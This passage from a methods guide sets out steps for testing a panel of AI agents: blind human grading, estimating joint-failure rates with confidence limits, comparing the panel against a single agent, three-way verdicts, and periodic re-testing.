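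6. Have people grade the answers without knowing which agent wrote them. On yes-or-no tasks, they can save time by grading a random sample of the answers on which the agents agree. A second person should check every joint failure and a random sample of the apparent successes.
7. Calculate the weighted joint-failure rate and its upper limit, and report the number of tasks, the number of joint failures, both error rates and φ. To estimate uncertainty, resample whole tasks with all their runs. If there were no joint failures, resampling will wrongly give an upper limit of zero. For a simple random sample, use the rule of three instead.
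8. Compare the result with the best single agent on the same tasks. If the panel is not clearly better, the extra agents may not be worth their cost.
9. Reach one of three verdicts, as *AgentAssay* (2026) recommends: pass if the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the limit, fail if it is all on the wrong side, and otherwise inconclusive. In one of its examples, an agent had to succeed at least 85% of the time. After 50 trials, the interval for its success rate still reached down to 78.9%, so the verdict was inconclusive.
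10. Repeat the test when a model, instruction, tool or source changes, or when the mix of tasks shifts. Between tests, keep grading a small random sample of the agents' work.

The team should also decide before the test whether an inconclusive result will lead to more testing. Suppose it plans to stop after 30,000 tasks if there are no joint failures, but continue to 47,000 if there is one. Each row of the table at the start of this section assumes a test of fixed length, with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a rate of 1 in 10,000. The option to extend the test raises that risk to about 8%, so the team would need a somewhat longer test to keep it at 5%.
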